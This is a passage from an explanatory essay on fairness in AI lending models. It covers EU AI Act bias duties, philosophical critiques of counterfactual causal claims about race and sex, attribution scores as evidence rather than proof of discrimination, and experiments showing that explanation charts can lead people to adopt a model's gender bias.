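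The EU's AI Act adds duties to look for bias in "high-risk" systems, which include most tools for recruitment and for judging people's creditworthiness. Developers must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent those biases. They may use sensitive data such as ethnicity for this purpose if it is strictly necessary and they follow safeguards. Developers must also monitor their systems after sale, and the organisations that use the systems must monitor how they operate. None of these duties specifically requires attribution scores.

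The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as lending and hiring. A lender needs to check which date is in force.

### Race and sex as causes

Splitting a gap into causal parts relies on imagining the same person with a different race or sex. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019), the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued that this misunderstands what race is. In her view, a person's neighbourhood, schooling and income, and the ways people respond to them, help make race the social category it is, so one could not switch a person's race while keeping those circumstances the same.

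Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann applied the argument to machine learning in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). A causal arrow connects two things that could in principle vary separately, but some connections are constitutive, meaning that one thing is part of what the other is. Having a child, for example, is what makes someone a parent by definition, not a cause of becoming one. If living in a segregated district is part of what it means to belong to group 0, then the arrow from A to P is a mistake, and the split into direct and indirect effects no longer makes sense.

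One reply is to treat the perception of race as the cause. James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed this in 2011, and many experiments work this way. In 2004, for example, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers made-up CVs and found that those with White-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Kohler-Hausmann objects that an experimenter still has to decide which details signal race and which to hold fixed, and that this decision requires a prior theory of what race is. That seems right, but an experiment that depends on such a theory can still be informative.

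Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson (2014) interpret such a split as an estimate of how much of a gap would remain if one equalised something that people can change, such as income. This interpretation requires no view about what would happen if somebody's race were different. In the toy lender's case, giving both groups the same mix of postcodes would remove the whole gap of 0.48.

The objection has little force against tests that only change the entries on an application form, but much more against the claim that a particular applicant would have got the loan if she had been White, or against a calculation that needs the finances she would then have had. Kohler-Hausmann also argues that calling an action discrimination is partly a moral judgement about how it treats a social group. If so, even a perfectly measured causal effect cannot by itself establish whether an action was discriminatory.

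### Evidence, not proof

A more modest view is that attributions are evidence of social disparities, but not proof of discrimination. On this view, a high score for postcode is a reason to ask why postcode is informative. Banks may once have refused to lend in Black neighbourhoods, for example, which left residents with less wealth and more defaults. Historical records, causal studies and the people affected can help to answer that question, and the answer will often be several conditions, with no single main cause.

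This view also affects who should respond. A tool that advises refused applicants to move house makes them responsible for a fault that may lie in the model. The bank is in a better position to change how it uses postcodes.

The strength of the evidence depends on how often fair lenders would produce the same score, and a score that is common among them cannot be strong evidence by itself. In an invented example, 10% of lenders discriminate, and postcode scores highly in 80% of their models and 40% of other lenders' models. A high score then raises the probability of discrimination only from 10% to 18%, because it doubles the odds from 1:9 to 2:9.

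### How people judge fairness from explanations

Someone has to interpret these scores, and many researchers have assumed that explanations help people make fairer decisions. In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Luca Deck and colleagues reviewed 175 articles and grouped their claims into seven types. They found that the claims were often vague, had little grounding in ethics, or did not match what the methods could do. The aims of explanations can also conflict. For instance, an explanation that makes people feel better about an unfair model makes it less likely that anyone will correct the model.

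Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested what happens when an explanation shows a proxy instead of the protected attribute. They asked 350 people in the United States to predict whether applicants for small loans would repay on time. The loans were real, but the researchers added each applicant's gender and university. They assigned genders so that 40% of women and 60% of men repaid on time, and trained models that learned this pattern. Some participants saw the applicant's gender, while others saw the university, which could be a women's college.

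Each participant judged ten applicants with the help of a model that predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women. About 60% of participants also saw a bar chart of how much each input contributed to the prediction. Everyone then learned that the model favoured men, and some of those who were shown applicants' universities also learned which universities were linked to women. All participants then judged ten more applicants.

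In the first round, charts that showed gender helped people recognise that the model was unfair, but charts that showed the university did not. In both cases, people who saw the charts accepted fewer women than people who did not, so their decisions were less equal. Some participants seem to have adopted the model's bias as their own, writing that applicants from women's colleges had not attended a good college. Participants without charts relied more on their own ideas about the colleges.

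The charts also made decisions more accurate, partly because the researchers had built the data so that women were less likely to repay, which meant that agreeing with the biased model raised the measured accuracy. The explanations made people rely more on the model's pattern. This made their decisions worse only if the pattern is treated as a product of past bias, as the researchers intended.

Telling people about the bias had different effects depending on what else they saw:

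| What participants saw | What they learned before round two | Recognised more unfairness | Decisions became more equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| University, no chart | The model favours men | No | No |
| University, no chart | The same, and which universities are linked to women | Yes | No |
| University and chart | The model favours men | Yes, on one of two measures | Yes |
| University and chart | The same, and which universities are linked to women | Yes | Yes |
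| Gender and chart | The model favours men | No | Not significantly |

The improvements deserve some caution because every participant received some information about bias between the rounds, so no group shows what a second round alone would have changed. The survey after the first round also asked whether the model was fair to different genders, which may have prompted people to think about gender fairness.

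Even clear information did not persuade everyone. One participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Another suspected that an applicant's college was for women only, but could not tell from the chart whether the prediction was biased.

Goyal and colleagues summarise earlier experiments that also found that noticing unfairness does not always lead people to correct it. In a study by Schoeffer and colleagues, explanations that highlighted protected attributes made people think a model less fair and overrule it more often, even when overruling it made the outcome less fair. Wang and colleagues found that explanations led people to make more unfair decisions, and that the effect continued after they stopped seeing the model's predictions.

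Goyal and colleagues also compared people who had both a chart and information about the bias with people who had neither. Those with both were better at recognising the bias, but their decisions were no more equal. The participants were not loan officers, who might do better. Still, a bank that shows attribution scores to its staff should measure how their decisions change before it counts their review as a safeguard.
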